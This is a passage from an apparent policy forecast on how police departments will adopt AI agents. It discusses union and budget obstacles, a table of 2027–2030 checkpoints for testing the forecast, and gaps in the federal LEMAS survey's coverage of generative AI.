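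Police unions can delay tools that monitor their members. In 2016 Boston's patrol officers' union sued unsuccessfully to stop a body-camera trial. Officers have since come to accept the cameras, and 82 per cent of agencies that used them told Henry and colleagues that their officers strongly supported keeping the programme. A tool that reduces paperwork should meet less resistance, unless a city proposes using it to cut jobs.

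Budgets will probably slow small departments the most. In the 2025 survey, 70 per cent of agencies with body cameras worried about continuing to pay for storing and managing the video, and 62 per cent about the cost of replacing cameras. Only 4 per cent worried that a lack of benefits threatened the programme. Including an agent in an existing contract avoids some of this pressure at first, but the supplier can raise the price at renewal.

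Together, these obstacles are a good reason to set lower adoption ceilings for levels two to four, but a weaker reason to expect slow growth among departments that want agents, because opponents of body cameras and plate readers rarely stopped a willing department from buying them.

### Signs that the forecast is failing

The table gives the range the forecast implies at earlier dates, from the slow purchase case to the update case. A result outside this range would mean that a ceiling, a start date or the assumed speed was wrong.

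| End of | What to count among large police departments | Forecast too high if | Forecast too low if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Routine official use of level one | Below 15% | Above 73% |
| 2028 | Routine official use of level two | Below 10% | Above 35% |
| 2029 | Routine official use of level three | Below 8% | Above 34% |
| 2030 | Policies that let a system's result justify a detention by itself | Not testable | Seven or more departments |

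Federal statistics do not yet include these counts. The questionnaire for the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *2024 Law Enforcement Management and Administrative Statistics (LEMAS) Survey* (2024) covers facial recognition, plate readers, gunshot detection and computer models that predict where crime will occur. Its technology section has no question about generative or agentic AI. A useful survey would randomly sample departments, separate trials from routine use, and ask what the software may do before a person reviews its work. It would still miss much of the unapproved use that Handlogten describes as invisible to most agencies.

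The deadline for the forecast about evidence is the end of 2029. If no sound controlled evaluation of a police search agent has appeared by then, half of the eventual buyers will probably have committed to buying one without that evidence, unless adoption is as slow as CompStat's. If more than a tenth of the departments using such an agent drop it within two years of a disappointing trial and give the trial as their reason, evidence has more influence on police technology than the earlier cases suggest.
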